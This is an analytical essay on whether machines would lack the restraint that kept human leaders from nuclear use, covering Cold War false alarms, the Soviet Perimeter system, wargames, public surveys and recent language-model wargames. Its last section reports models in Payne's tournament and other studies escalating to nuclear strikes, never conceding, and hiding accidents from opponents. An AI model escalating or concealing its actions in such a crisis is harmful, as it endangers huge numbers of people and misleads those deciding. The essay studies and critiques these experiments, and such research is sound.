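On 9 November 1979, American warning computers showed a massive Soviet missile attack to the North American air defence headquarters in Colorado and other command posts, because someone had fed a training scenario into the live system. Fighters took off, as did the aircraft from which a president could command a war, though without President Jimmy Carter on board. Within minutes, officers had checked the satellites and radars directly and found no missiles.

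On 3 June 1980 the displays again showed incoming missiles, in numbers that kept changing and differed between command posts. Bomber crews started their engines. A faulty computer chip worth less than a dollar had put false numbers into messages that should have reported no missiles, and it caused another false warning three days later.

Petrov's reason for doubt would not have helped in 1979, because the training scenario was meant to look like a full attack. A second source showed that the alarm was false. Suppose an alarm leaves a 9 per cent chance of a real attack, and officers then check a separate sensor that would detect 99 per cent of real attacks and almost never raises a false alarm. If that sensor detects nothing, the chance falls to about 0.1 per cent. A program could make this comparison as well as a person, and faster, if its designers had connected it to the original sensors,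 but a program that read only the final display would have treated the training scenario as a real attack.

Soviet officials knew that such errors happened. Miles quotes Vadim Zagladin, a senior party official, who observed that American computers often mistook flocks of geese or forest fires for Soviet attacks. Zagladin thought his own government should be just as sceptical of any system its scientists built.

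### Perimeter

The Advisory Board estimated that in a real attack, Soviet leaders might have ten minutes at most to confer, agree and issue orders, perhaps while moving to a bunker. If they failed to authorise a launch, the missiles would not be fired. The country had three general secretaries in under three years, all seriously ill in office. Marshal Nikolai Ogarkov, the chief of the General Staff, published articles that may have been a veiled request for advance authority to launch.

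Perimeter, the Soviet solution, went into service in 1985. The leadership could switch it on in a crisis. It monitored Soviet territory for nuclear explosions, using sensors for light, radiation and shocks in the ground, and checked whether it could still communicate with the high command. If it detected explosions and could not reach the high command, authority passed to a small crew of officers in a deep bunker. They could launch rockets that would fly across the country and transmit launch orders to the surviving nuclear forces.

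Perimeter's designers considered a fully automatic version, which some writers call the Dead Hand, but the Soviet leadership decided against it. People still had to switch the system on and send the final order. Keeping a crew made sense because the technical conditions could give false readings together. An earthquake or a nuclear accident, for example, might shake the sensors and cut communications at the same time. If each condition gave a false reading once in 1,000 crises, two independent false readings would coincide only once in a million, but with a shared cause the figure could be close to once in 1,000. In such a case, an officer in the bunker might notice something the sensors had missed.

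How much protection the crew offered is uncertain. The officers would have had orders, authority granted in advance, evidence of nuclear explosions and no one to consult. A crew selected for obedience might have launched as reliably as an automatic system. Still, because the crew could intervene, Perimeter avoided the fault for which Kahn rejected his Doomsday Machine.

Perimeter could have encouraged restraint. Valery Yarynich, a Soviet officer who worked on it, described it as protection against a hasty decision. A leader who trusted it could wait out a doubtful alarm, knowing that retaliation would follow even if the alarm was real and he was killed. Schelling made the same argument for forces that could survive an attack. The argument applies only to a system that acts after nuclear explosions, because one that launched on a satellite warning could have been triggered by sunlight reflecting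 off clouds.

Perimeter, however, had very little effect as a threat, because Moscow kept it secret throughout the Cold War. Its main audience was the Soviet leadership. Russian commanders have since said that it remains in service.

### Present rules on human control

Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have since said publicly, in some form, that people will stay in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons, according to *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026). The seven are the United States, Russia, China, Britain, France, India and Pakistan. North Korea and Israel are the exceptions.

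The commitments differ in strength. The statement Biden and Xi agreed on in November 2024 is a political understanding with no means of verification. The American law for fiscal year 2025 sets out a policy that AI should not compromise the principle of requiring positive human action to carry out a president's nuclear decision, but it does not prohibit AI in warning, intelligence or planning. North Korea's 2022 nuclear law, by contrast, provides for an automatic and immediate nuclear strike if an enemy attack endangers its command system. This delegates the launch decision in advance, though the law does not specify whether a machine or a subordinate would carry it out.

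In the autumn of 2025, more than 100 countries at the United Nations voted for a resolution on the risks of using AI in nuclear command, control and communications. The United States and Russia, the two largest nuclear powers, voted against it and against a separate resolution on autonomous weapons. Their votes suggest that they will resist having other states define what human control requires. The votes do not show that either government wants a machine to launch its missiles, and both have said they do not want that.

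### Whether leaders would hand over the decision

The fourth premise of the pessimists' argument, that a machine would have real influence, therefore looks weak if influence means authority to launch. A June 2026 essay in AI Frontiers argues that no leader would give up this decision, and adds to the legal and political reasons described earlier. It notes that China's command rules reserve the decision for the chairman of the Central Military Commission, who also leads the party. It also argues that an elected leader who proposed giving a machine this authority would probably lose office before making the change, since only 3 per cent of Americans think people should always or almost always trust information from AI.

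The essay also argues that armed forces have little use for AI in this role. AI helps them find and hit moving targets in repeated, rapid attacks, as American and Israeli forces did thousands of times in the 2026 war with Iran. Nuclear weapons are for large targets that planners have usually chosen in advance, so armed forces don't need AI to find or destroy them.

This argument is persuasive about choosing targets in peacetime but less so about retaliation, where a machine is attractive because it would still work if the leaders were dead. Soviet leaders guarded their authority at least as closely as any leaders today, yet they funded Perimeter. Eisenhower gave his commanders advance authority to use nuclear weapons for much the same reason, and some players in wargames have chosen to automate their launches. Still, the Soviet decision to keep a crew in the bunker supports the essay's main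 claim, because even a government that badly feared losing its leaders would not leave the last step to a machine.

Soviet experience with computer advice, however, counts against the essay's claim that leaders would trust their own judgement over a machine's. Leaders' confidence in their own judgement does not protect them when a machine's output matches what they already believe. RYAN gave a precise number to something Andropov already feared, and the search for supporting evidence produced reports that officers in the field did not believe.

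AI Frontiers accepts much of this in its account of human error. It notes that AI-generated images have already misled leaders of nuclear powers, and that governments will find it much harder to assess a rival's AI than to count its missiles. It predicts that opposing military systems will first meet in a real conflict, because neither side will reveal its own beforehand. Its greatest concern is still the short warning that hypersonic weapons would give. People under pressure tend to settle on the first ideas they hear, as Kennedy nearly did on 16 October 1962, and with so little warning they would have no time to hear objections.

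The essay concludes that governments should prioritize limits on such weapons over bans on AI in nuclear command, which it regards as symbolic. Limits would help, but the two measures address different faults. Longer warning would have given Petrov's superiors more time to wait for the radars, but it would not have fixed RYAN, which produced monthly reports based on wrong assumptions about what it was measuring. Requiring a human to decide would not have fixed RYAN either, since humans were already deciding. Correcting it would have taken someone with the authority to question the model's assumptions and access to the officers in London who doubted their own reports.

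## Wargames and surveys with human decision-makers

Researchers cannot rerun a Cold War crisis with a different president, but they can repeat a wargame with new players or one fact changed, and they can put the same choice to thousands of people in a survey. Players and respondents know that nobody will die, which limits what their choices prove. But they often explain their choices on the record, which presidents seldom did, so their explanations are useful evidence on whether something other than calculation keeps people from using nuclear weapons.

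### Two Cold War games at RAND

The closest evidence to a direct comparison between calculation and judgement comes from the RAND Corporation. In the mid-1950s, two of its divisions built rival simulations of the superpower conflict, both called the Cold War Game. Nuclear weapons were used several times in the mathematicians' version but never in the social scientists' version. John Emery reconstructed both games from RAND's archives in *Moral Choices Without Moral Language*.

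The mathematicians, led by Olaf Helmer and Alexander Mood, wanted a game they could repeat, and hoped it might one day test real strategies. The players jointly ran 19 countries, each with an economy of five commodities. They traded, formed alliances, sabotaged one another, overthrew governments and fought wars, in which they could use atomic weapons. Helmer wanted political experts to help build the model and supply its data, but not to use their intuition while it ran. He described the human player as something like an analogue computer that receives stimuli and produces strategic decisions.

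The rules fixed the effects of a hydrogen bomb attack in advance. If nobody had hit the attacker that year, or the target the year before, the target lost half of its capital and 30 per cent of its population and armed forces. Otherwise it lost 30 per cent of its capital and 15 per cent of its population and armed forces. A heavier attack did the same damage in all cases. Minutes from May 1954 describe a round in which the American and Soviet players began with hydrogen bombs, after which the player running a "synthetic Middle East" occupied both countries. The final round covered about two years of game time and ended when atomic war broke out.

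The social scientists, led by Hans Speier and Herbert Goldhamer, thought this absurd and designed a game with very few fixed rules. Teams played the governments of the United States, the Soviet Union and Western Europe, and submitted their moves in writing to referees. The referees could reject anything a real government would not or could not do, and could leak a true or false version of a move to the other side. A "Committee on Nature" added famines, riots and the deaths of important people. The game was made slow to give players time to argue and to defend their decisions.

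RAND ran this version four times between February 1955 and April 1956. The first two rounds were trials lasting a few days, and the third took four weeks of half-time work. In the fourth, three senior diplomats from the State Department joined RAND's specialists, and the teams worked on it almost full-time for a month. W. P. Davison of RAND reported that players acquired "a sense of crushing responsibility", which sometimes left them exhausted. People who had called for bold policies in print or in the classroom became as cautious as the officials they had criticised. Davison added that they judged real foreign policy differently afterwards.

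### Emotion or the rules

Emery attributes the difference to emotion. He argues that the realism of the social scientists' game made players feel how serious their decisions were, which engaged their empathy and moral intuitions even though nobody in either game argued in moral terms. He draws on David Hume's idea that moral judgement depends on sympathy, and on Aristotle's idea that good choices come from weighing the particular case rather than applying a rule. He also argues that if self-interest or deterrence alone produced restraint, both groups should have shown it.

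That last step is hasty, because the self-interested choice depends on the payoffs. In the mathematicians' table, striking first halved the share of a country's people and forces that an ordinary reply could destroy. Schelling's model of surprise attack shows how such an advantage can lead calculating players to war, and that advantage alone may explain the opening exchange of hydrogen bombs. However, the table dates from 1955, and the players in the 1954 round may have used different rules.

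The games also had different players, and the social scientists chose theirs for their knowledge of the countries they represented. The mathematicians' players could see one another's boards. Emery concedes that nobody knows why these players were so ready to use the bomb, and that they may have been testing the limits of the game or not taking it seriously. The social scientists' referees could veto a reckless move, and in one of the rounds Emery describes, their Soviet team chose an outwardly peaceful policy, which gave the Americans little reason to consider nuclear weapons.

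Four plays are also very few. If each had carried a 30 per cent chance of nuclear use, all four would still have ended without it about 24 per cent of the time. Davison was hardly a neutral witness either, since he later directed the same kind of game at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT).

The comparison therefore doesn't show that emotion caused the restraint, though Davison's report makes it plausible that emotion contributed. It also doesn't compare people with a machine, since people chose the moves in both games. The mathematicians' game is better evidence of how people may behave when a formal model has already expressed deaths as percentages. This matters for decision support, because a president might read such a table in a crisis.

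### Officials in 26 wargames

The social scientists' format spread to MIT and the State Department. Pauly studied the records of 26 American political and military games from 1958 to 1972, whose players included diplomats, officers and civilian strategists. Players were reluctant to use nuclear weapons whether or not their opponents had them, even when a nuclear strike would have helped tactically. According to Emery, they used them in only two games, when American troops faced serious defeat, and regretted it afterwards. In December 1950, the Joint Chiefs of Staff had wanted to keep the option of using nuclear weapons in Korea in the same circumstances.

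Pauly searched the records for the reasons players gave. The figures below come from a review in which the political scientist Jan Ludvik reported the results (2019, *Article Review 120*). Players in one game could give several reasons.

| Reason for not using nuclear weapons | Games in which players gave it | Games in which it was the only reason |
|---|---|---|
| Deterrence (fear of retaliation or escalation) | 12 | 5 |
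| Practicality (no military need) | 9 | 1 |
| Reputation | 8 | 0 |
| Ethics | 3 | 0 |
| Precedent | 1 | 0 |

Ludvik accepts that the games were realistic enough to learn from, but he doubts that the records can show which reasons were sufficient on their own. Only deterrence and practicality appear alone. The other three reasons may have influenced players only when combined with something else.

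Ludvik also considers about a quarter of Pauly's coding decisions debatable. In EPSILON, a 1972 game, players saw no real role for nuclear weapons in a limited action and also feared escalation. Pauly counted this as deterrence, though it fits practicality as well. In another game, DETEX, players could not see how nuclear bombing would deter further attack, and Pauly coded the passage as ambiguous. Both of Ludvik's corrections would raise the count for practicality, not the count for ethics. He gives the count for ethics as three games in one part of his review and two references in another.

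A more serious objection is that some scenarios may have given players no reason to use nuclear weapons, in which case non-use is not puzzling. Pauly's appendix describes one scenario only as a crisis in Poland. Ludvik points out that it might have resembled Hungary in 1956, when few people would have expected NATO to use nuclear weapons. Under the definition of restraint used here, a game without a serious case for force provides no evidence about restraint, and some of the 24 peaceful games may have been of that kind.

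DETEX is a better test because its designers tried to make small nuclear weapons as attractive as possible and to minimise the risk of using them. The players still declined to use them and gave a practical reason. Since the designers had tried to remove the practical objections, it is reasonable to suspect that the players also had reasons they did not state.

Many players took the games seriously. In a later survey of people who had played political and military games at MIT, 64.9 per cent of the 77 respondents described their emotional involvement as extreme or intense. During the Cuban missile crisis, the Pentagon official John McNaughton remarked that events showed how realistic Schelling's games had been.

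Realism and senior players did not always produce caution, however. In 1983 the Pentagon's most senior officers took part in a secret game called Proud Prophet, in which a conflict escalated to nuclear war. Lawyers, Guns and Money's *Nuclear War Games* (2024) calls this unsurprising because escalation has no natural stopping point once a state has brought nuclear weapons into a conventional war. If that is right, even people who are reluctant to use a first nuclear weapon may be unable to stop the escalation that follows.

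The design of a scenario can also make nuclear use too easy. *Politically Unthinkable*, a 2024 article on American debates about a Soviet first strike, examines why nuclear weapons are used in planners' scenarios but not in practice. It recommends that designers include the political obstacles that leaders face in real crises. Without these obstacles, a scenario is closer to the mathematicians' game, even when the players are senior.

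### Schelling's games on Berlin

Some of the best-documented games took place in September 1961, weeks after the border closed in Berlin. In a memorandum of 22 August, *Proposed Game on the Berlin Situation*, Nitze (1961) invited officials to a weekend exercise that Schelling had helped to design. News of it could have done harm during the crisis, so the organisers disguised it as a "Conference on NATO Long Range Planning". The proposed players included Bundy, Kaysen, Acheson and Henry Kissinger, then a Harvard professor.

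A Red team and a Blue team of about four people each began with military action imminent or under way. At each session, both teams wrote down their next move, the replies they expected and how they would respond to each. A control team then carried the two strategies forward to the next decision and added events in other countries. The players had to find the best strategy for their side, but did not have to imitate Soviet or American leaders. Nuclear forces were part of the game if events led there.

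The Hoover Institution's *BERLIN CRISIS Game, 1961* (1961) records a four-move game on 8–11 September and another at Camp David at the end of the month. Jacquelyn Schneider, director of Hoover's wargaming programme, says the outcome was close to the status quo, with some conventional fighting but no nuclear war. She says both sides thought they had won, and that players drew on the experience during the Cuban crisis a year later. The invitation had warned that a single game could not prove much or predict events.

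A participant in several games of this type told WGBH that he had expected them to escalate easily. The organisers of his first game had planned to study what would happen at Strategic Air Command headquarters, because they thought a war in Europe would quickly become nuclear. After many games, almost nothing had happened there. The control teams fed players false information about each other to provoke them, but this rarely worked.

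He offered two explanations. Senior American officials were cautious and would not do in a game what they would think reckless in life, and they assumed that Soviet officials were the same. The second explanation is a belief about probabilities. Players who thought a Soviet attack unlikely needed strong evidence to change their minds, and a machine that assigned an attack the same low probability would have discounted the false reports too.

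One of these games also tested an agreement that four NATO governments had made in advance about what they would do at each of three stages of a crisis. Their officials played for two and a half days to see whether it helped. Afterwards they all agreed that its main effect was to make them stop arguing about what to do next and start arguing about which stage they had reached. They used the same arguments as before. The players still needed judgement, but now they used it to classify the situation. A program given that agreement would have had to decide the stage by itself, and the response would have followed automatically.

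### Teams that chose to automate

More recent games have enough players to compare groups. For *Hacking Nuclear Stability*, Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer (2023) ran the same crisis with 580 people in 115 teams, at universities, military colleges and a nuclear laboratory, and online. About 71 per cent of the players were American, and 16 per cent had expertise in nuclear affairs. Each team acted as the cabinet of an invented country whose equally strong, nuclear-armed neighbour had stirred up an uprising in a border region. In a second scenario, the neighbour invaded and was considering a nuclear first strike.

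The organisers varied two facts at random. Some teams were told that they had a cyber weapon that would probably stop the enemy from launching its nuclear weapons. Some were told that the enemy had such a weapon against them. Others were told both facts or neither.

No team used nuclear weapons in the first scenario. In the second, 81 per cent put their forces on nuclear alert, but only 9 per cent launched a nuclear attack. Every team that launched one had the cyber weapon. The rate was 21 per cent among teams that had the weapon and were not vulnerable themselves, and 11 per cent among those that had it but were vulnerable. The teams were divided about equally, so 21 per cent is about six teams, too few for the exact figure to be reliable.

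Schneider and colleagues conclude that the nuclear taboo remains strong, and some of the players' behavior supports them. One team called firing nuclear weapons a Rubicon that it did not want to cross first, and another removed its head of government for wanting to use them. But the pattern across groups looks more like calculation. A moral prohibition should apply whether or not a cyber weapon has made the enemy easier to disarm, yet nobody launched without that advantage. Many vulnerable teams also held back because they doubted their own weapons would work. The removal of the head of government is better evidence that a cabinet can restrain its leader than that individuals will restrain themselves.

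The cyber weapon also made players overconfident. The organisers had described the weapon and the vulnerability in almost the same uncertain terms, but players tended to trust the weapon and play down the vulnerability. In the second scenario, more than 30 per cent of the teams that had no such weapon included one in their plans anyway. A program would not have invented a capability that was missing from its data, though a language model might.

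The vulnerable teams tried to protect their ability to retaliate. Schneider and colleagues write that many of them gave launch authority to lower commanders or automated it, though they do not say how many. One team planned to emphasise "dead hand orders". Another wanted to announce that every nuclear site, including submarines, could retaliate by itself after a nuclear attack or if the country was losing the war. A third authorised its commanders to launch nuclear weapons in reply to a successful cyberattack on its command network.

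That third plan is more dangerous than Perimeter, which needed evidence of nuclear explosions before it passed on any authority. A network can fail for many reasons other than an attack. The plan resembles North Korea's 2022 law, which the teams in most of these sessions could not have known about.

The players were not heads of state, had about three hours, and risked nothing by delegating, so their choices are only weak evidence against AI Frontiers' claim that no leader would delegate. Some players hoped that announcing the change would discourage the enemy. Schwartz and Horowitz's case for automated threats depends on such announcements working, but the game had no live opponent, so it could not test this.

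### What the public would accept

Officials seem more careful than other people. Students at Stanford University who played similar games in the 1960s were less cautious than the officials in Pauly's records. Ludvik warns against treating public surveys as a guide to what decision-makers think. Surveys are still useful for testing whether a taboo exists in society at large, because researchers can change one detail of a scenario and see how many answers change.

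In *Atomic Aversion*, Press, Sagan and Valentino found that public attitudes toward using nuclear weapons depended largely on their military usefulness. Members of the public who opposed nuclear use mostly feared setting a precedent that might lead other states to use nuclear weapons against America or its allies. Officials mentioned precedent in only one of Pauly's 26 games.

Sagan and Valentino returned to the question in 2017. According to Washington Monthly's *Nuclear Testing*, they showed three nationally representative groups of American adults invented news stories about a war with Iran. The stories posed a choice like the one Truman faced in 1945. The United States would win either way, but it could fight on and lose about 20,000 soldiers, or end the war by dropping a nuclear bomb on an Iranian city. A large share of respondents chose the bomb.

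Other experiments support the same conclusion. A researcher writing in Lawfare asked people in the United States and India about hypothetical nuclear attacks, varying which country carried them out. Support ranged from 37 to 54 per cent and was no lower when the attacker was an ally or partner than when it was the respondents' own government. However, none of the targets had nuclear weapons, so respondents had no reason to fear the kind of retaliation that officials mentioned most often.

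*When Our Minds Go Nuclear* (2026) varied the death tolls in the Iranian scenario. In 2024 the researchers surveyed 2,957 American adults, with equal numbers of men and women and nearly equal numbers of Democrats and Republicans. One group was told that continuing the war would kill 100 American soldiers, while others read figures of up to 40,000 or no figure. The bomb would kill either 100,000 or 2 million Iranian civilians.

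People who opposed nuclear weapons became more willing to use them as the expected American losses rose. Even a loss of 100 soldiers produced significant support for the larger bombs, and support was lower when the scenario did not mention American deaths. If the only aim was to save lives, anyone who chose to kill 2 million civilians to save 100 soldiers valued each soldier's life above the lives of 20,000 Iranians. Few designers would build that ratio into a machine. A machine that weighted all lives equally would have continued the ground war in every version, unless it estimated that the fighting would kill more Iranians than the bomb.

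Some of the respondents' feelings worked against restraint. The researchers asked eight questions about punishment and related attitudes, including the death penalty, abortion, gun ownership and whether some people deserve to suffer. People who gave harsher answers to any of them were more likely to support a nuclear strike. Protectiveness towards one's own soldiers also increased support, while the size of the enemy's losses dulled people's reactions. The wish to punish is as human as the compassion that Brookings sees in human leaders, and that compassion may extend mainly to their own side.

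Later in the survey, respondents could choose among the ground war, the smaller bomb and the larger one. Some who had been appalled at killing thousands of civilians came to accept it as a lesser evil once they could compare it with killing millions. A simple scoring model would not have this fault, because its fixed values for each outcome would rank the war and the smaller bomb in the same order with or without the larger bomb. Kaysen's raid also seemed more acceptable when compared with SIOP-62.

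Surveys have their own distortions. These respondents were paid volunteers on a website who had to choose between a ground war and a nuclear strike and could not negotiate. They answered alone, with no colleagues to persuade and no responsibility for the result, almost the opposite of the social scientists' game at RAND. Answers also depend heavily on the question. Western publics that support nuclear strikes in some experiments support abolishing nuclear weapons in other polls.

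Information can move people back towards restraint. World BEYOND War's *Awareness of the Specific Harm Caused by Nuclear Weapons Reduces Americans’ Support*, a campaign group's summary of an academic study, reports that vivid details of a nuclear attack's effects made Americans less willing to support one, on both moral and self-interested grounds. This is consistent with Emery's view that people hold back when a game makes the consequences feel real, but the study called the taboo on nuclear use, if there is one, "fragile".

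Most of this evidence counts against a strong public taboo. *Nuclear Shibboleths*, an article on why states have not used nuclear weapons, calls the survey evidence impressive, if contested, but argues that the flawed theory behind it limits what it can explain. The objection has some force because a norm can restrain governments even if most citizens don't share it. Officials may follow it because of their training or because they expect allies to punish them for breaking it.

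### Reasons that people leave unsaid

In Pauly's records, officials talked mostly about retaliation, military usefulness and reputation. This seems to contradict the second premise, that something other than calculation held leaders back. On this evidence, a system that weighed the same consequences would usually have held back too.

But people do not always state the reasons behind their decisions. Emery argues that strategists had learned to treat moral objections as emotional and inexpert, so a player horrified by a strike would have called it impractical. He cites research on weapons scientists at the Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California, who privately thought about the ethics of their work while each believed that the others did not. If officials behaved the same way, the three games in which players gave ethical reasons are a minimum, and the transcripts cannot show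 how many other games involved such reasons.

Concern for reputation may also be indirectly moral. Players who feared that allies or voters would condemn a nuclear strike were calculating consequences, but their calculation favored restraint only because other people thought a strike was wrong. A machine could make the same calculation as long as its designers kept its estimate of that reaction up to date, but it would stop holding back if the public's moral aversion faded.

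Surveys of the public limit how much unspoken moral objection we can attribute to officials. Respondents answer anonymously and have no professional image to protect, so they should be freer than officials to say that a strike would be wrong. Yet many support a strike, and in *Atomic Aversion* the opponents mostly gave reasons of self-interest. It seems more likely that officials differ from the public because they know more about nuclear war and expect to be held accountable for their decisions than because they have stronger moral feelings.

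The games therefore support only a modest form of the second premise. Officials usually reasoned about consequences, but they had to use judgement to weigh one against another. Davison thought responsibility made them careful. If he was right, a machine could affect restraint even when it only gives advice, because an official who follows its recommendation may feel less responsible for the result.

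## Experiments with language models

Since 2024 researchers have tested language models with wargames and multiple-choice questions about nuclear crises. The results are the most direct evidence on the pessimists' third premise, that a machine would lack whatever held human leaders back, but they seem to contradict one another. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 chose nuclear use in fewer than 2 per cent of its answers in one experiment and in nearly all of its answers in another.

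### The first wargames

In 2024 Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues published a wargame in which a single language model played eight invented countries at once. Elbaum and Panter, who later reused the design, describe it in *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025). Over 14 simulated days, each country chose from 27 actions ranging from peace talks to nuclear attack. All five models the team tested escalated early on, often suddenly and unpredictably, though they rarely used nuclear weapons.

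GPT-4-Base escalated the most of the five models. It was the only one that had not gone through reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and developers train it to give the kind those people prefer. In a policy brief on the study, Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI warned that models might make fewer emotional decisions than people but still be less predictable and more likely to escalate.

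The same year, Max Lamparth and colleagues ran a rarer kind of study, which compared models with national security experts in a game about a crisis between the United States and China. According to Jensen and colleagues, the models could be more aggressive than the experts, and the models' responses shifted when the scenario changed. The game had no nuclear options, so it can't show whether the experts would have refused a nuclear strike that the models chose.

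### Payne's tournament

The experiment that drew the most attention appeared in February 2026. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had three models, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, Google's Gemini 3 Flash and OpenAI's GPT-5.2, play the leaders of two invented nuclear powers. Each pair of models played six games and each model played itself once, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. The two states resembled the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. State Alpha had 1,944 nuclear warheads and 16 army divisions, and State Beta had 347 warheads and 140 divisions.

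On every turn, each model assessed the crisis and its opponent's credibility, then forecast the opponent's next move. Next, it announced a signal of what it intended to do and chose an action, which could differ from the signal. Both sides moved at the same time. At low levels of conflict, Claude's actions matched its signals 84 per cent of the time, but at higher levels most of its actions went further than it had signalled.

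The models chose from 30 actions on a ladder that Payne adapted from Herman Kahn. The actions ranged from complete surrender to a nuclear attack on the enemy's capital and population centres. Payne gave each action a number, from −95 to 1,000, but showed the models only the descriptions.

He also added accidents. Whenever a model chose an action at the level of nuclear signalling or above, the program had a 5 to 15 per cent chance of replacing it with an action one to three rungs higher. Only the affected side learned that the move was an accident. Accidents happened on 46 turns, in 18 of the 21 games.

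The prompts invited models to consider telling the opponent about an accident, but none did, and models treated their opponents' accidents as deliberate. This is a serious fault in a crisis adviser. An adviser that assumed every hostile act was government policy would have blamed Khrushchev for the U-2 shot down over Cuba, although the Soviet crew fired without Moscow's approval.

### What the 95 per cent figure counts

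News reports of the tournament repeated the same figure, 95%, but people interpreted it in two ways. The headline of King's College London's own notice, *King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises* (2026), refers to threats, while Live Science's headline, *AI war games almost always escalate to nuclear strikes, simulation shows*, refers to strikes.

Both versions come from Payne's paper. In his results, he reports that both sides engaged in nuclear signalling in 95 per cent of the games, and at least one side did in all of them. In a later passage on the nuclear taboo, he reports tactical nuclear use, meaning nuclear strikes on the battlefield, in 95 per cent of the games. With 21 games, each figure amounts to 20 games, so both statements can be true. Payne also makes the claim about tactical use in a quotation in the university's notice, below the headline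 about signalling, and in his own summary for general readers (Payne (2026), in *Shall we play a game?*).

However, "tactical use" includes some actions in which no weapon is fired, because Payne counts every action numbered 450 or higher. These include a limited strike on a military target (450) and a campaign of several strikes (725), but also a threat against major cities (850) and a final warning (950). Payne mentions three cases in which a side threatened a strategic strike before anyone had used a tactical weapon. If these were in three separate games and nobody fired a nuclear weapon later in them, nuclear weapons were actually used in 17 games, or 81 per cent.

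Accidents also inflate the count of nuclear use. "Nuclear Threat" is one rung below "Limited Nuclear Use", so an accident could turn a threat into a strike. A critique on the forum LessWrong, *strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*, points out that Payne's totals include actions that accidents had escalated. The share of games in which a model deliberately fired a nuclear weapon may therefore be somewhat lower than 95 per cent, though it was clearly high.

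The share of individual choices is much smaller. According to the same critique, even the most aggressive model took actions at 450 or above at most 11 per cent of the time. The table shows how often each model won and how far it escalated. The win columns exclude games that models played against themselves, and the other columns count those games twice, once for each side.

| Model | Wins without a deadline | Wins with a deadline | Reached 450 or higher | Reached 850 or higher | Reached all-out nuclear war |
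|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1 of 4 | 3 of 8 | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 0 of 4 | 6 of 8 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

### All-out war and deadlines

All-out nuclear war occurred in three games. GPT-5.2 never chose it but reached it twice, when accidents escalated the final warning it had chosen in one game and the campaign of tactical strikes it had chosen in the other. Payne writes at one point that GPT-5.2 "proved willing" to go that far, but his own account of the accidents contradicts this.

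Gemini made the only deliberate choice of all-out war, on the fourth turn of a scenario about fear of a first strike. According to the prompt, the enemy was preparing a massive nuclear attack, the side that struck first would probably survive, and failure to act first meant "certain destruction". A player in Schelling's model of surprise attack would also strike on those terms, because the probability of being attacked is far above any reasonable threshold for striking first. The choice shows that Gemini accepted the prompt's premise. Claude, given the same scenario, began by returning its forces to their starting positions. It noted that the intelligence behind the warning had significant gaps, and that acting on the warning could cause the war Claude was trying to prevent. Petrov reasoned similarly about the satellite alarm.

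Deadlines affected GPT-5.2 more than the other two models. In games without one, its median peak was 175, which means moving tactical weapons forward, and it crossed the 450 line in 17 per cent of them. With a deadline, its median peak was 900 and it crossed the line every time. Gemini twice predicted that GPT-5.2 would hold back, as it usually had, just before GPT-5.2's largest attacks. On the last turn of a contest over mineral deposits, GPT-5.2 wrote that nuclear use was extremely dangerous but that the alternative was "certain strategic defeat", then used a nuclear weapon and won.

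Payne concludes that a model which looks safe under one time frame may be dangerous under another. He concedes that he cannot fully separate the effects of the deadlines from those of the scenarios, because no scenario appeared both with and without a deadline. Some of the deadline scenarios also steered models towards nuclear weapons. One included a demand for "decisive nuclear action", and another included a statement that all options must be considered despite the taboo. But the prompt for the mineral contest did not mention nuclear weapons, and GPT-5.2 still used them in both of its games, so the deadline or the winner-take-all rule was apparently enough to lead it to use them.

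Payne's program ended the game on the stated turn and gave victory to whichever side held more territory. Deadlines in real crises are less firm; Khrushchev, for example, set one for Berlin in 1961 and then dropped it.

### A game that rewarded escalation

Eight of the 30 actions involved giving something up, from a symbolic gesture of restraint to surrender. No model took any of them in about 650 choices. The most accommodating action the models chose was a return to pre-crisis positions, which they picked 45 times. Payne calls the absence of concessions puzzling and alarming. He suggests that training may teach models to escalate but not to capitulate, or that they treat any concession as ruinous to their reputation.

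A simpler explanation lies in the rules. After each turn, the side that had chosen the higher action gained territory in proportion to the gap between the two actions, and a lead of five points won the game. Strategic threats gained little until one side had crossed the 450 line, so a side that wanted to gain from its threats had a reason to cross it. If both sides chose all-out nuclear war on the same turn, the game counted it as mutual destruction, but if only one side chose it, that side gained territory. Deaths did not affect the score. Winning under these rules is very close to the victory on points that Wiener warned about.

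The rules also did not allow a settlement. A game could end only in conquest, surrender, mutual destruction or a count of territory at the last turn. In Payne's game, Kennedy's two decisions of 27 October 1962, over the missiles in Turkey and the downed U-2, would both have lost him territory, and neither could have ended the crisis. A model that never conceded may therefore have been responding sensibly to the rules.

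The wording of the scenarios also pushed the models toward using nuclear weapons. The historian Joseph Campo argues in *Do AIs Use Nukes 95% of the Time?* that telling a model it will be annihilated if it hesitates amounts to baiting it, and that no Cold War crisis presented leaders with stakes that high. He adds that in American naval wargames of the 1980s, NATO was expected to use a tactical nuclear weapon if Soviet tanks broke through in West Germany, so on that view the models did what human planners had written down.

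Payne answers a related criticism, that the Cold War setting primed the models to act out history. His main reply is that the setting did not dictate what the models did, because three models given identical profiles and scenarios behaved very differently. This also partly answers the complaint about scoring. When GPT-5.2 played itself in a scenario about alliances, the game lasted 40 turns and neither side went beyond nuclear signalling, although escalation would have gained territory there too. The rules did not compel anyone to escalate, but they did ensure that a restrained model lost to an unrestrained one, and models could see the territory changing hands each turn.

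League and Dawson (2026), two analysts at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, came across some evidence on this point by accident. *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* describes their wargame between two nuclear-armed states with an old border dispute. The AI players set their own goals and could write any move they liked. They avoided war but staged nuclear demonstrations. League and Dawson then gave one state, Red, new tactical nuclear weapons, and the players again avoided war, this time without any demonstrations. In the third version, League and Dawson told Red to resolve the dispute on its own terms, and the game went nuclear.

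League and Dawson suggest that escalation comes from the objective a game sets and not from the model's disposition. They present this as an alternative to Panda and Reddie's view that models escalate because of the texts they learned from. League and Dawson acknowledge that three versions with a few runs each cannot decide between these explanations. Their players also differed from Payne's in two ways, since they had free moves and no assigned goal. The two explanations are compatible, because an order to win might lead a model to draw on the strategic literature about winning.

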